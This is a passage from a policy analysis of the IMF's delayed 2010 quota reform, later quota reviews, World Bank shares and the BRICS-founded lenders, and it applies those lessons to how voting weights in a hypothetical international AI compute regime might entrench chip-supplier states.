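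The House's bill on foreign spending for 2016 had again left out the IMF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2016*. In December, however, negotiators added the reform to a $1.1 trillion spending package. The Congressional Research Service's *Summary* (2015) lists oil exports, expiring tax provisions, cybersecurity and visas among the package's other subjects. On 18 December the package passed the House by 316 votes to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33, according to the Bretton Woods Committee (2015), an American group that had lobbied for the reform. Legislators voted on the whole package, so the totals do not show how many wanted to change the IMF's quotas.

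The law allowed the United States to consent to an increase of SDR 40.87 billion in its quota (U.S. Code's *Quota increase*), with several conditions:

- Before transferring the money, the Treasury had to certify that it had taken "all necessary steps" to seek an end to the systemic exemption.
- The American director had to consult Congress before approving very large loans, and the Treasury had to report on whether the borrower could sustain its debts.
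- American participation in the NAB would end in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it.
- The Treasury had to report every year on the IMF's work, and the Congressional Budget Office had to examine how the budget counted the risk of American contributions.

The Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) judged that these conditions would do much less damage than five years of inaction had. Still, Congress had used its approval of a voting reform to obtain changes in lending policy, which the reform did not cover. At a House hearing in March 2016, the chair told Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew that Congress had passed needed reforms, "even if they weren't the reforms the Administration wanted".

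The amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, less than six weeks after the vote in Congress. By then, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016), members with close to 98 percent of quotas had consented to their increases and could now pay for them.

The wait had also delayed the next round of changes, the fifteenth review, which the IMF had put on hold to help the 2010 reform through. The review missed its January 2014 deadline, a new one in January 2015, and then the treaty's limit of 15 December 2015. In January 2016 the Executive Board proposed finishing by the 2017 annual meetings, and later that year the date slipped again, to 2019 (IMF (2016)).

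The new shares were out of date before they took effect. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a calculation by Edwin Truman, a former Treasury official, that quotas would have had to shift another five percentage points to emerging economies to match the world economy of 2015. China would have received about four-fifths of that.

### Testing the three causes

The United States had a large share of the votes, the amendment needed an 85 percent majority, and Congress had to approve American acceptance. One way to judge how much each of these mattered is to ask whether the reform would have passed without it.

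If the United States had held less than 15 percent of the votes, it could not have blocked the amendment alone, but the other members would have had to accept it almost unanimously. By March 2015, 146 members with 77.07 percent of the votes had accepted. Besides the United States, 41 members with about 6 percent had not. If some of the American votes had been transferred to the other members in proportion to their existing votes, the same 146 members would have reached 85 percent only once the American share had fallen to about 8 percent. This calculation probably overstates the difficulty, because some of the 41 may have seen no reason to hurry while Congress was holding up the amendment. Still, a slightly smaller American share would not have guaranteed that the amendment took effect.

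A lower threshold would have made more difference. The other members had 83.3 percent of the votes, so with a threshold of 80 percent they could have brought the amendment into force without the United States. In March 2015 the members that had accepted it were still three percentage points short of 80 percent, and about half of the other non-US votes would have closed the gap. The quota increases would then have taken effect, since members with 80 percent of quotas had already consented. The American vote share would have fallen as other members paid for their increases, giving Congress a strong reason to act quickly.

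The United States might not have accepted such a rule without keeping more votes, since the move to an 85 percent threshold had let it give up votes without losing its veto. The administration could also have blocked the package in the governors' 2010 vote, which required 85 percent as well.

High thresholds also cause delay even when the largest member cooperates. Congress authorised acceptance of the IMF's 2008 amendments in June 2009, according to the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. A year later, only 78 members with 74.4 percent of the votes had accepted the voting amendment (IMF), and it did not take effect until March 2011 (IMF (2011)). The process took almost three years, so the 2010 reform would probably have been slow even with a willing Congress.

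The clearest counterfactual is that without the need for congressional approval, the reform could have taken effect at least two years earlier. In January 2014, the Associated Press was already describing that approval as the last remaining step. The administration had supported the reform from the beginning, and the American votes together with those of the members that had accepted by March 2015 would have come to almost 94 percent, far more than the amendment needed.

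In 2009, however, Congress approved the earlier amendments and a large emergency commitment in the same law, during a financial crisis and with Democrats in control of both chambers. The US veto and the IMF's threshold were the same then, but the politics in Washington later changed. Republicans held a majority in the House from 2011, and spending had become a constant source of conflict. The administration also added to the delay by waiting until 2013 to make a formal request. The refusals in Congress account for a little under three of the five years.

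A reluctant legislature can hold up a reform for the whole organisation only when its country's votes are needed. Other members also required parliamentary approval, but none of the 41 that had not accepted the reform by March 2015 could block it alone. All three causes were therefore necessary for the stalemate, but Congress was the one that led the United States to block a reform it supported.

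The founders of a compute regime could choose its voting weights and thresholds, but they would have little influence over how a supplier state's legislature handled later changes. They could, however, decide whether other members had to wait for that legislature to act. The IMF linked its quota increases to the amendment, so while Congress delayed, the United States lost no votes and China gained none.

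## The IMF and World Bank since 2016, and how emerging economies responded

Since the 2010 reform took effect in January 2016, the IMF has completed two more general reviews of quotas, and neither shifted votes towards emerging economies. The World Bank agreed one further shift, in 2018. Meanwhile, China, India and their partners began running the international lenders they had founded while the 2010 reform was awaiting approval by the US Congress.

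### The fifteenth and sixteenth reviews

The fifteenth review ended in February 2020 with no increase in quotas. The first Trump administration opposed an increase because it thought the IMF had enough money, and its veto was enough to prevent one. Members instead doubled the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), the IMF's standing credit lines.

This suited the United States because credit lines earn no votes and the IMF could not activate them without American agreement. Congress authorised the American contribution in March 2020, in its COVID-19 emergency law. It probably acted so quickly mostly because of the pandemic, but the request also avoided the objection to the 2010 reform that moving money into quotas would weaken American control over it.

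On 15 December 2023, at the end of the sixteenth review, the governors agreed to raise every member's quota by 50 percent. The increase would take the total from about SDR 476 billion to about SDR 715 billion without changing any member's share of quotas or votes.

Some members wanted quota shares realigned. The governors instead set a deadline of June 2025 for progress on ways to change the shares in the seventeenth review, according to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques. The Group of 24 (G-24), through which developing countries coordinate their positions on international finance, complained that a review without realignment damaged the IMF's "legitimacy and credibility".

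China, India, Brazil and Russia have all consented to the quota increase anyway. A larger quota still raises a member's normal borrowing limit and makes the IMF less dependent on temporary loans from governments. China has committed SDR 15.6 billion in such loans, for which it receives no votes.

### Why an equal increase is still waiting

The terms of the quota increase differ from those of 2010 in ways that make American approval both essential and more expensive, even though the increase would take votes from nobody. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that it would preserve the American veto and give no other country more power relative to the rest.

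| | 2010 package | 2023 package |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in total quotas | 100% | 50% |
| Realignment | Yes | None |
| Consent needed for quota increases | Members with 70% of quotas, plus a treaty amendment | Members with 85% of quotas |
| Total US commitment | Roughly unchanged | Up by about SDR 32 billion |

According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), no member's quota can rise until members with 85 percent of all quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had done so. The remaining 59 included the United States, which had 17.4 percent of all quotas. If every other member consented, the total would reach only about 82.6 percent. The highest possible total was slightly lower at that stage because Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent.

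A second condition comes from the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), whose participants agreed to reduce their credit lines as quotas grow. Participants holding 90 percent of the credit must consent to the reduction. By the same date, 38 of the 40 participants had consented, but they held only 83.90 percent. The United States and Finland had not consented, and the United States held almost all of the remaining credit.

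If the governors had kept the 70 percent test from 2010 without attaching an amendment, the increase could have started by October 2025, but only for members that had consented. If the 132 consenting members had gone ahead alone, the American vote share would have fallen from 16.5 to about 12 percent, too little for a veto. In 2010 the governors protected the American veto by linking the quota increase to a treaty amendment. The 2023 package had no amendment, but its 85 percent threshold gives the same protection. The other 190 members must again wait for Congress.

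Members originally had until 15 November 2024 to consent to the quota increase. The Executive Board can extend this deadline by a simple majority of votes cast, and it did so by six months each in November 2024, May 2025, November 2025 and May 2026. The fourth extension, recorded in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), ran to 15 November 2026. A limited search found no announcement of a fifth extension or of the increase taking effect.

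The delay has had little effect on the IMF's ability to lend so far. Most governments whose temporary loan agreements with the IMF were due to end in 2024 have extended them, many until the end of 2027 if the quotas have not risen by then. In October 2025, six lenders had not yet ratified their extensions, which reduced the IMF's lending capacity by about 2 percent. The IMF said it had adequate resources. Supporters of the quota increase therefore cannot tell Congress that the IMF is about to run out of money.

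### Congress in 2025 and 2026

In its budget request for 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to approve the quota increase. Debevoise and Bombassaro's *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* attributes the request's failure largely to a disagreement over cost among the Treasury, the White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office. The Treasury still regards a quota payment as an exchange of assets with no budget cost.

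The Congressional Budget Office uses a fair-value approach, which sets the government's cost at what a private investor would charge to bear the same risk. *Estimating the Budgetary Cost of U.S. Commitments to the International Monetary Fund* (Falkenheim and Shafeek 2026) explains the office's reasoning. Countries default on the IMF much less often than on other lenders, but the IMF lends to countries that private investors avoid, and it bears a cost when they pay late, even if they eventually pay in full. A new estimate in early 2026 put the cost lower, and the administration repeated its request for 2027.

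The United States would have to commit more new money than in 2010, when a cut in its credit line offset its quota increase. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let the country add SDR 41.5 billion to its quota and would cancel authority for SDR 9.2 billion of its credit line. Its total commitment would rise by about SDR 32 billion, or $44 billion at the April 2025 exchange rate. Much of the new quota money would replace temporary loans from countries such as Japan, China and Germany, but the United States has made no such loans.

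French Hill, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, offered this text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Several of its conditions concerned China. The United States would have to oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the SDR basket unless the Treasury reported favourably on China's exchange-rate policy and its treatment of indebted countries. Another clause would lower the limit on SDR allocations that the Treasury can support without a new law, from the size of the American quota to half of it, and would count allocations over eight years toward that limit. As in 2015, the quota legislation also covered other IMF business.

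The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8290* (2026), an April 2026 text offered by Pete Sessions of Texas, would require the Treasury to report to Congress before the IMF considered any proposal to increase China's voting power. If China failed any of several tests on its exchange-rate policy and economic data, the U.S. governor at the IMF would have to vote against the proposal. The president could waive the requirement in the national interest, and it would lapse after seven years.

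During the dispute over the 2010 reform, leaders in Congress mostly gave reasons unrelated to China's share of the vote. The Sessions text would make that share a matter of American law. This is closer to entrenchment than anything in the earlier dispute, although China could in principle meet the text's tests. Because the United States has a veto, instructing its governor to oppose a change in quotas would be enough to stop it.

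Some conservatives opposed the quota request itself. In *Why Is Trump Funding the Globalist IMF?*, the Committee to Unleash Prosperity objected that the request included no reforms to stop the IMF from promoting tax increases or rescuing borrowers from Chinese lenders. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, was still optimistic in April 2026 that Congress would approve the increase that year, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters.

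The House passed its version of the defence bill in July while the measure was stalled in the Senate, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). It is unclear whether that version included Hill's amendment, which would have needed a separate appropriation anyway. Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *GOP Hopes Fade for Major Lame-Duck Agenda* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the House had trouble getting members to attend votes and adjourned on 19 November until the end of the month. Bills that do not pass by early January lapse with the old Congress, so supporters of the quota increase may have to start again in the new one.

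### What the seventeenth review can change

The June 2025 deadline passed without a new formula. That April, members had decided to proceed in stages and agree on general principles first. The IMF published these a year later as the Diriyah Guiding Principles. They call for quota shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members, while "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share, up or down, in a single review.

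The principles do not define "excessive", so members will have to negotiate the size of each step. The existing formula would give China 14.6 percent of quotas, compared with its actual 6.4 percent. In 2010 China gained about 2.4 percentage points, the largest gain of any member. If the IMF limited China to a gain of that size in each review, closing the gap would take four reviews. With a review every five years, that would take about twenty years, even if China's share of the world economy stopped growing.

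Changing votes gradually has some merit at the IMF, where a country's share of world output usually moves slowly and a sudden loss of votes could lead a large contributor to withdraw its support. The same rule would work less well in a compute regime. The world's stock of AI compute is more than tripling each year, so a country's share could change more between two reviews than the rule would allow its votes to change over several.

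Under the principles, all members should also carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner", but the principles include no penalty for a member that does not. The United States had already missed three deadlines for the sixteenth review when the Executive Board considered the principles.

In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the case for future quota reviews had to rest on the IMF's need for resources, and that any realignment had to follow from a new formula (Bessent, 2026, *Statement by Mr. Bessent*). In October he repeated both conditions and added that the IMF has sufficient resources, as summarised in *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

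Each condition is defensible, but together they leave little room for a realignment. Members normally shift quota shares by distributing new quotas unevenly, and if the IMF already has enough money, there is no case for new quotas to distribute. A new formula would also need the support of members that might lose from it, such as Japan, whose actual share is well above its calculated one. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, argue that the two largest shareholders prefer to keep their positions at the expense of smaller states.

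The review is due to end in 2028. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques warn that another failure to change the shares would severely damage the IMF's credibility. They note that emerging and developing economies produce 60 percent of the world's GDP but have only 40 percent of the votes.

That comparison depends on measuring GDP at purchasing power parity. At market exchange rates, the group's share of world output is only about 41 percent, nearly the same as its share of the votes. Within the group, however, the two shares differ widely. China has about 18 percent of world output and 6 percent of the votes, while the other emerging and developing economies have about 23 percent of output at market rates and 34 percent of the votes. At purchasing power parity, those other countries are under-represented too.

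China has a grievance whether economies are measured at market rates or at purchasing power parity, but many of its allies have one only at purchasing power parity. A formula that relied entirely on market rates could shift votes from those allies to China.

### Shares at the World Bank

The World Bank agreed to its own voting reform in April 2010, eight months before the IMF did. It raised the vote share of the countries it classed as developing or in transition by 3.13 percentage points, to 47.19 percent. China's share rose from 2.77 to 4.42 percent, which made it the third-largest shareholder. Jakob Vestergaard and Robert Wade objected in *Protecting Power* (2013) that the Bank's category included some high-income countries. They calculated that low- and middle-income countries had only about 38 percent of the votes after the reform.

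The Bank also agreed to review its shares every five years. In 2016 its members adopted a formula that weights GDP at 80 percent and contributions to the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, at 20 percent. Rich donors could therefore raise their calculated share by giving more to the fund, a kind of voluntary contribution that the IMF's formula does not count.

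In 2018 World Bank members agreed to a capital increase that would raise China's vote share again, from about 4.5 to 5.7 percent. The first Trump administration supported it after obtaining changes in lending policy, including higher charges for better-off borrowers such as China. The United States gave up only about a tenth of a percentage point and kept its veto over amendments to the Bank's charter.

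Neither the World Bank's 2020 review nor the next one, which began in 2025, produced agreement on a further shift in shares. Bessent welcomed the conclusion of the second review in April 2026 and proposed only that governors help low-income countries buy the shares already set aside for them in the 2018 increase. A poor country can therefore be entitled to more votes and still not get them, because it cannot easily pay for the shares.

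### What emerging economies have asked for

The BRICS group, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has complained about IMF votes at its summits for more than a decade. In its Delhi declaration of March 2012, it expressed concern at the slow pace of quota reform. At the Fortaleza summit in July 2014, the five leaders said they were "disappointed and seriously concerned" that the 2010 package had not taken effect.

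Emerging economies still objected to their IMF quota shares after the reform package took effect. When BRICS, by then a group of ten, met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its finance ministers agreed a joint position on quotas for the first time. They asked for a realignment to raise the share of emerging and developing economies without coming at the expense of developing countries. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the summit that two-thirds of humanity lacked proper representation in global institutions created in the twentieth century. China's central bank has made similar requests in its statements to the IMF's ministerial committee.

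The BRICS can agree on those terms more easily than on figures. The existing formula would benefit China but not the other emerging and developing economies as a whole. To protect those economies, the group would need a different formula, and the advanced economies would have to give up more.

BRICS members also still borrow from the IMF. Ethiopia, which joined BRICS in 2024, has 0.09 percent of the IMF's votes and is drawing on a four-year IMF programme, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). A government in that position cannot easily threaten to leave over its vote share.

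### Lenders with other voting rules

At Fortaleza the five BRICS countries also founded two lenders. The New Development Bank finances infrastructure, like the World Bank, and the Contingent Reserve Arrangement is set up to provide emergency currency, like the IMF. China had proposed a third lender, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), in October 2013, and it opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members.

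| Lender | How members get votes | Who can block major decisions | Use by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Development Bank | By capital, in equal amounts for the five founders | Any two founders | About $40 billion approved |
| Contingent Reserve Arrangement | 5% equally, the rest by money promised | Any member, since major decisions need consensus | No loans |
| AIIB | Mostly by capital; 12% equally, plus a fixed number for each founder | China alone | Over $60 billion approved |

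At the New Development Bank, each of the five founders subscribed $10 billion and started with 20 percent of the votes, although China's economy was larger than those of the other four combined. The most important decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the support of four founders, so no founder has a veto. No newer member can hold more than 7 percent of the votes, and the founders together must keep at least 55 percent. That floor protects the founders against dilution more firmly than the IMF's treaty protects the United States, which would lose its veto if its vote share fell far enough.

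The founders of the New Development Bank could hold equal votes partly because China accepted less influence than its money could have bought. Equal shares also limited the bank's size, since each founder had to contribute as much as the others and South Africa's economy was about a thirtieth the size of China's. In its first ten years, the bank approved roughly as much lending as the World Bank's main lending arm now commits in one year.

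The Contingent Reserve Arrangement uses the IMF's method on a smaller scale, combining votes weighted by contribution with votes shared equally among members. China promised $41 billion of the $100 billion total, Brazil, India and Russia promised $18 billion each, and South Africa promised $5 billion. With the equal votes included, China has 39.95 percent of the vote, Brazil, India and Russia have 18.1 percent each, and South Africa has 5.75 percent. Requests for money need a simple majority, so China can approve a loan with any one of Brazil, India and Russia, and those three can approve one without China.

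The reserve arrangement also depends on the IMF, because a member without an IMF programme can draw only 30 percent of its limit. When the pandemic hit South Africa in 2020, the government borrowed $4.3 billion from the IMF and $1 billion from the New Development Bank. It could have requested $3 billion from the reserve arrangement without an IMF programme, but did not.

China's position at the AIIB resembles that of the United States at the IMF. China has about 26.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions, including changes to the charter, need 75 percent of the votes and two-thirds of the members. India, the second-largest shareholder, has about 7.6 percent and is the largest borrower. When China had the chance to write the rules for a large lender, it kept contribution-weighted voting and gave itself a veto. China evidently objects to its share of the votes at the IMF rather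 than to weighting votes by contribution.

### Were votes the reason?

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Congress was to blame for all three lenders. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, blamed it for the AIIB in 2015. The best evidence for a link is in the BRICS declarations. In the Delhi declaration, BRICS leaders complained about quota reform and asked their finance ministers to study a new development bank. In the Fortaleza declaration, they repeated the complaint and announced two of the three lenders.

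*Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, argues that governments dissatisfied with an international institution they cannot change from inside may turn to another one or create a competitor. The theory fits the BRICS well, but it appeared before either new bank had opened. It shows that frustration over votes could plausibly have led to the new banks, but not that it did.

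Other motives were strong too. The Delhi and Fortaleza declarations both cited the need for infrastructure to justify the development bank, and the Asian Development Bank had estimated that Asia needed about $8 trillion in infrastructure between 2010 and 2020. By 2014 China had nearly $4 trillion in reserves earning low returns, and its construction companies wanted work abroad. A bank based in Beijing also brought China prestige and let it set lending priorities, which a few more percentage points at the IMF would not have done.

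The AIIB's membership also suggests that frustration over IMF quotas was not the only reason countries sought alternatives. Britain, Germany and France joined in 2015 despite American objections, although all three have larger IMF quota shares than the fund's formula would give them. They wanted influence in the new bank and good relations with China. Asian governments had also looked for alternatives to the IMF long before the 2010 package. After the financial crisis of 1997–98, they built a network of currency agreements called the Chiang Mai Initiative, largely because they resented the conditions on IMF loans.

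The case that discontent over IMF votes led emerging economies to create new institutions is therefore strongest for the reserve arrangement, which does the same job as the IMF and which its founders announced alongside their complaint about quotas. The case is weaker for the New Development Bank and weakest for the AIIB, which China would probably have wanted even if Congress had approved the IMF reform in 2012. But approval would have given the United States a better argument when it asked its allies not to join the AIIB.

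Use of the three lenders suggests that competition came from a different source, China's rescue lending. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2023) counts $240 billion in Chinese rescue loans to 22 countries between 2008 and 2021, most of it through currency swap agreements with China's central bank. Borrowers had no vote on how China lent the money, and China did not have to share control with anyone. The reserve arrangement, whose votes were carefully balanced, lent nothing in its first ten years.

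In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Phillip Lipscy argues that an institution adapts to shifts in power when its members have good alternatives to it, and resists when they do not. Development lending has many providers, whereas a crisis lender works best when nearly every country contributes, so Lipscy's argument implies that the World Bank will adjust its voting shares more readily than the IMF. Lipscy's study of the two institutions' history finds that the World Bank has done so.

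The recent record only partly supports Lipscy's reasoning. The World Bank increased China's share in 2018, two years after the AIIB opened, while the IMF has not changed China's share since the 2010 package. But China's share at the Bank started lower and is still slightly smaller than its vote share at the IMF. The Bank's last two reviews also failed, although borrowers had more alternatives than before. By Lipscy's reasoning, a compute regime would have little reason to revise its votes while importing states had nowhere else to buy advanced chips, and more reason once some of them had built their own supply.

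## Testing whether compute weights would entrench suppliers

At the IMF, a member with a veto can block new vote shares, which entrenches the old ones even after the world economy has changed. A compute regime could have the same problem. If its members voted on who gets chips, and chips counted towards later votes, the members in control could also use each decision to strengthen their position for the next, a problem the IMF mostly avoids.

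Voting weights can become outdated in any organisation where members that would lose votes can block changes to them. Voting power reinforces itself only if those who hold it can influence who gets chips and those chips count in the voting formula.

### When votes decide who gets chips

Suppose supplier states hold 80 percent of the world's compute and importing states hold 20 percent. Votes follow installed compute exactly, and the regime recalculates them every year. The world's stock doubles each year, and no chips wear out.

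In this example, suppliers hold 80 of the world's 100 units of compute, which gives them 80 percent of the votes, and another 100 units arrive in the first year. If the regime divides the new units by vote share, suppliers receive 80 and hold 160 of the 200 units, which is still 80 percent. If importers can buy 40 percent of the new units, suppliers receive 60 and their share falls to 70 percent. But if suppliers use their votes to take 90 percent of the new units, their share rises to 85 percent.

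| Division of new chips | Suppliers' share at start (%) | After 1 year (%) | After 2 years (%) | After 3 years (%) | Long-run share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By vote share | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Importers buy 40% | 80 | 70 | 65 | 62.5 | 60 |
| Suppliers take 90% | 80 | 85 | 87.5 | 88.75 | 90 |

Each year, the suppliers' share moves halfway towards their share of the new chips. An early lead therefore fades quickly unless suppliers also get most of the later chips. Dividing chips by vote share preserves the starting shares indefinitely, although the rule sounds neutral. An importing state that joined with 1 percent of the world's compute would keep 1 percent, however much money and electricity it could offer.

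Importers' compute grows in all three cases. Even when suppliers take 90 percent of the new chips, importers go from 20 units to 90 in three years, but their share of the votes falls to little more than half its original level. Suppliers could truthfully say that the regime was expanding access.

With 80 percent of the votes, suppliers acting together could take 90 percent of the new chips even if that decision needed a 70 percent majority. A year later they would have 85 percent of the votes, enough to pass any decision alone under the IMF's highest threshold. If importers could buy 40 percent of the new chips, suppliers would fall below 70 percent in the second year and need importers' support. But suppliers could foresee this and vote to end the sales while they still had the votes. An open market would protect importers only if suppliers wanted to keep selling or the treaty prevented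 them from voting to stop.

The suppliers' share also depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, as Stanford HAI estimates it has since 2022, selling importers 40 percent of new chips would bring the suppliers' share down to 66 percent in one year and below 61 percent in three. A regime that limited chip production for safety reasons would slow this shift. If the stock grew by only 10 percent a year, suppliers would still have 75 percent after three years of selling importers the same proportion of new chips. A production cap would therefore protect the votes of whoever already had the most chips, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

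### Why money quotas work differently

IMF votes have little direct effect on members' GDP, the main variable in the quota formula. China's economy could far outgrow its votes because China did not need the IMF's permission to build factories. In a regime that divided chips by vote share, a rising country could not outgrow its votes this way, because they would limit its growth in compute.

The IMF has a weak form of the same feedback. A member with a larger quota receives more SDRs in a general allocation, SDRs count as reserves, and reserves are part of the quota formula. But reserves have little weight in the formula, and general allocations are rare.

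Money is also easier to share than chips. Borrowers repay IMF loans, so the IMF can lend the same money again, and governments can agree to provide more. A chip in one country's data centre is unavailable to another, and chips lose much of their value within a few years. Sastry and colleagues point out that new chip factories take years and many billions of dollars to build, so a regime could not quickly produce more chips to settle a dispute.

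A larger IMF quota brings a larger financial commitment, which gives members some reason not to want one. The United States accepted a smaller share of the votes partly to reduce that commitment. Installed compute is useful to its owner even without votes, so a member would have no similar reason to avoid adding more.

These differences limit what automatic updating can do. If the regime recalculated votes every year without members' approval, no member could use a veto to keep outdated weights. The regime in the example already does this, and suppliers can still raise their share of the votes to almost 89 percent. Fixed weights would have held it at 80 percent. But if importers bought 40 percent of new chips, fixed weights would leave suppliers with 80 percent of the votes and 62.5 percent of the compute after three years. That gap is 17.5 percentage points, compared with about eight points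 between China's IMF quota share and the higher share that the formula gives it.

### Export controls as they stand

The United States can already influence other countries' compute without a vote. A US Commerce Department rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers likely smuggling routes. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. US-based companies do not need a licence for their data centres in the five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

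The rule also restricts what data centres do with their chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing controls by using chips remotely.

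American politics influenced when importing states lost easier access to AI chips. The Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling to China, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The administration issued the rule just as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping.

The governments affected have responded cautiously. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was discussing the details with American officials, Indonesia was asking companies about the likely effects, and a Thai vice-minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres. These governments have reason to be careful, because the Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

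Controls like these could change votes in a compute regime. If votes followed ownership, the exemption for American companies would favour the United States, because an American company could equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. Suppliers could therefore reach a 90 percent share of new chips through their licensing decisions, even if the regime never voted on who should get them. To prevent votes from reinforcing themselves, a treaty would have to cover national export controls as well as the regime's decisions.

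### Pax Silica

The United States also works with other governments through Pax Silica, a group that the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, has no voting rule or method for dividing chips. Participants say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", which leaves open who counts as trusted and how much access they will get.

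In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as participants after a summit in June 2026. The United States makes a separate agreement with each partner and seeks to use what that partner does best. Bean regards the group as the best available means of pursuing American policy but finds few tangible results so far, and warns that the approach will suffer if partners do not see clear benefits.

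On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a further statement on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories plan five working groups, including one on cooperation across the supply chain. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

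Several large importers signed the San Francisco Declaration, while Taiwan and the Netherlands, both suppliers, did not, so the signatories are not a bloc of suppliers. China's Science and Technology Daily nonetheless called them an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). Singapore signed one day before the United States released the rule that restricted its purchases, so signing did not protect it.

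Pax Silica is therefore weak evidence about voting in a compute regime, but it does show that the United States can organise suppliers and importers without giving any of them a formal say over American exports. A binding vote would require the United States to give up some control over those exports.

### Divided suppliers and private owners

The worked example treats suppliers as one bloc, but their interests differ. A country that sells chipmaking machines may want more customers, while a country with leading AI companies may want to keep chips away from its rivals. Suppose one supplier has 45 percent of the votes, another has 35 percent, and importers together have 20 percent. Any two of the three can form a simple majority, so importers that voted together would have as much power as either supplier. The smaller supplier could join them to oppose the 90 percent allocation.

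This protection disappears if one supplier has more than half of the votes. If votes were based on the location of compute, the United States would have 72 percent and could pass any decision that needed a 70 percent majority, whether or not the other suppliers agreed. Taiwan would dominate similarly if only fabrication counted. Importers would benefit most from divisions among suppliers under a formula that combined several steps in the supply chain.

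Chip companies also have their own interests. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and American allies had protested. Importing states had no vote on the rule, but they shared an interest with companies that wanted to sell to them.

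Private ownership makes it harder for governments to divide chips among countries. The American companies that own most of the world's compute choose where to put it. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with American companies among its operators. If votes followed location, the chips there would count for the Emirates. Companies' choice of sites could then change countries' votes without any government deciding to do so.

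A regime could get around private ownership by buying the chips itself. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then resell them or rent out their capacity. Countries would have a strong reason to take part if the reserve were the main or only source of advanced chips. In one example, the reserve fills half of each order and holds the rest for at least six months while it reviews the risks.

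This reserve comes closest to the allocation in the example, though it is designed to control the pace of AI progress rather than to distribute votes. If its members voted by installed compute, each release of chips would also influence later votes. Members would have to decide whether chips still in the reserve counted, and for whom. Even without considering such a voting rule, Sastry and colleagues warn that a reserve like this could give its member states excessive power.

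### Importers' own supply

Importing states could weaken the suppliers' hold by making chips themselves. If the regime still divides suppliers' chips by vote share, but importers also make a tenth of the world's new chips for their own use, the suppliers' share falls from 80 percent to 76, 72.2 and 68.6 percent over three years.

Suppliers could respond by selling fewer chips. If they kept 90 percent of the chips they controlled, they would have 81 percent of all new chips, and their share would stay just above 80 percent. Importers would need to produce much more, or agree in advance on a minimum share of suppliers' chips.

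China has the most advanced independent chip industry among the countries under American restrictions, but its output is still small, and it has relied heavily on foreign chips. If China could add only its own chips, and these made up 4 percent of new supply, its share of the world's compute would fall from about 10 percent to about 6 percent in a year if world compute kept growing at its recent rate. Four percent is more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. Other Chinese designers and continued imports would slow the decline, but if votes were based on installed compute, export controls could still reduce China's votes while its chip industry was growing.

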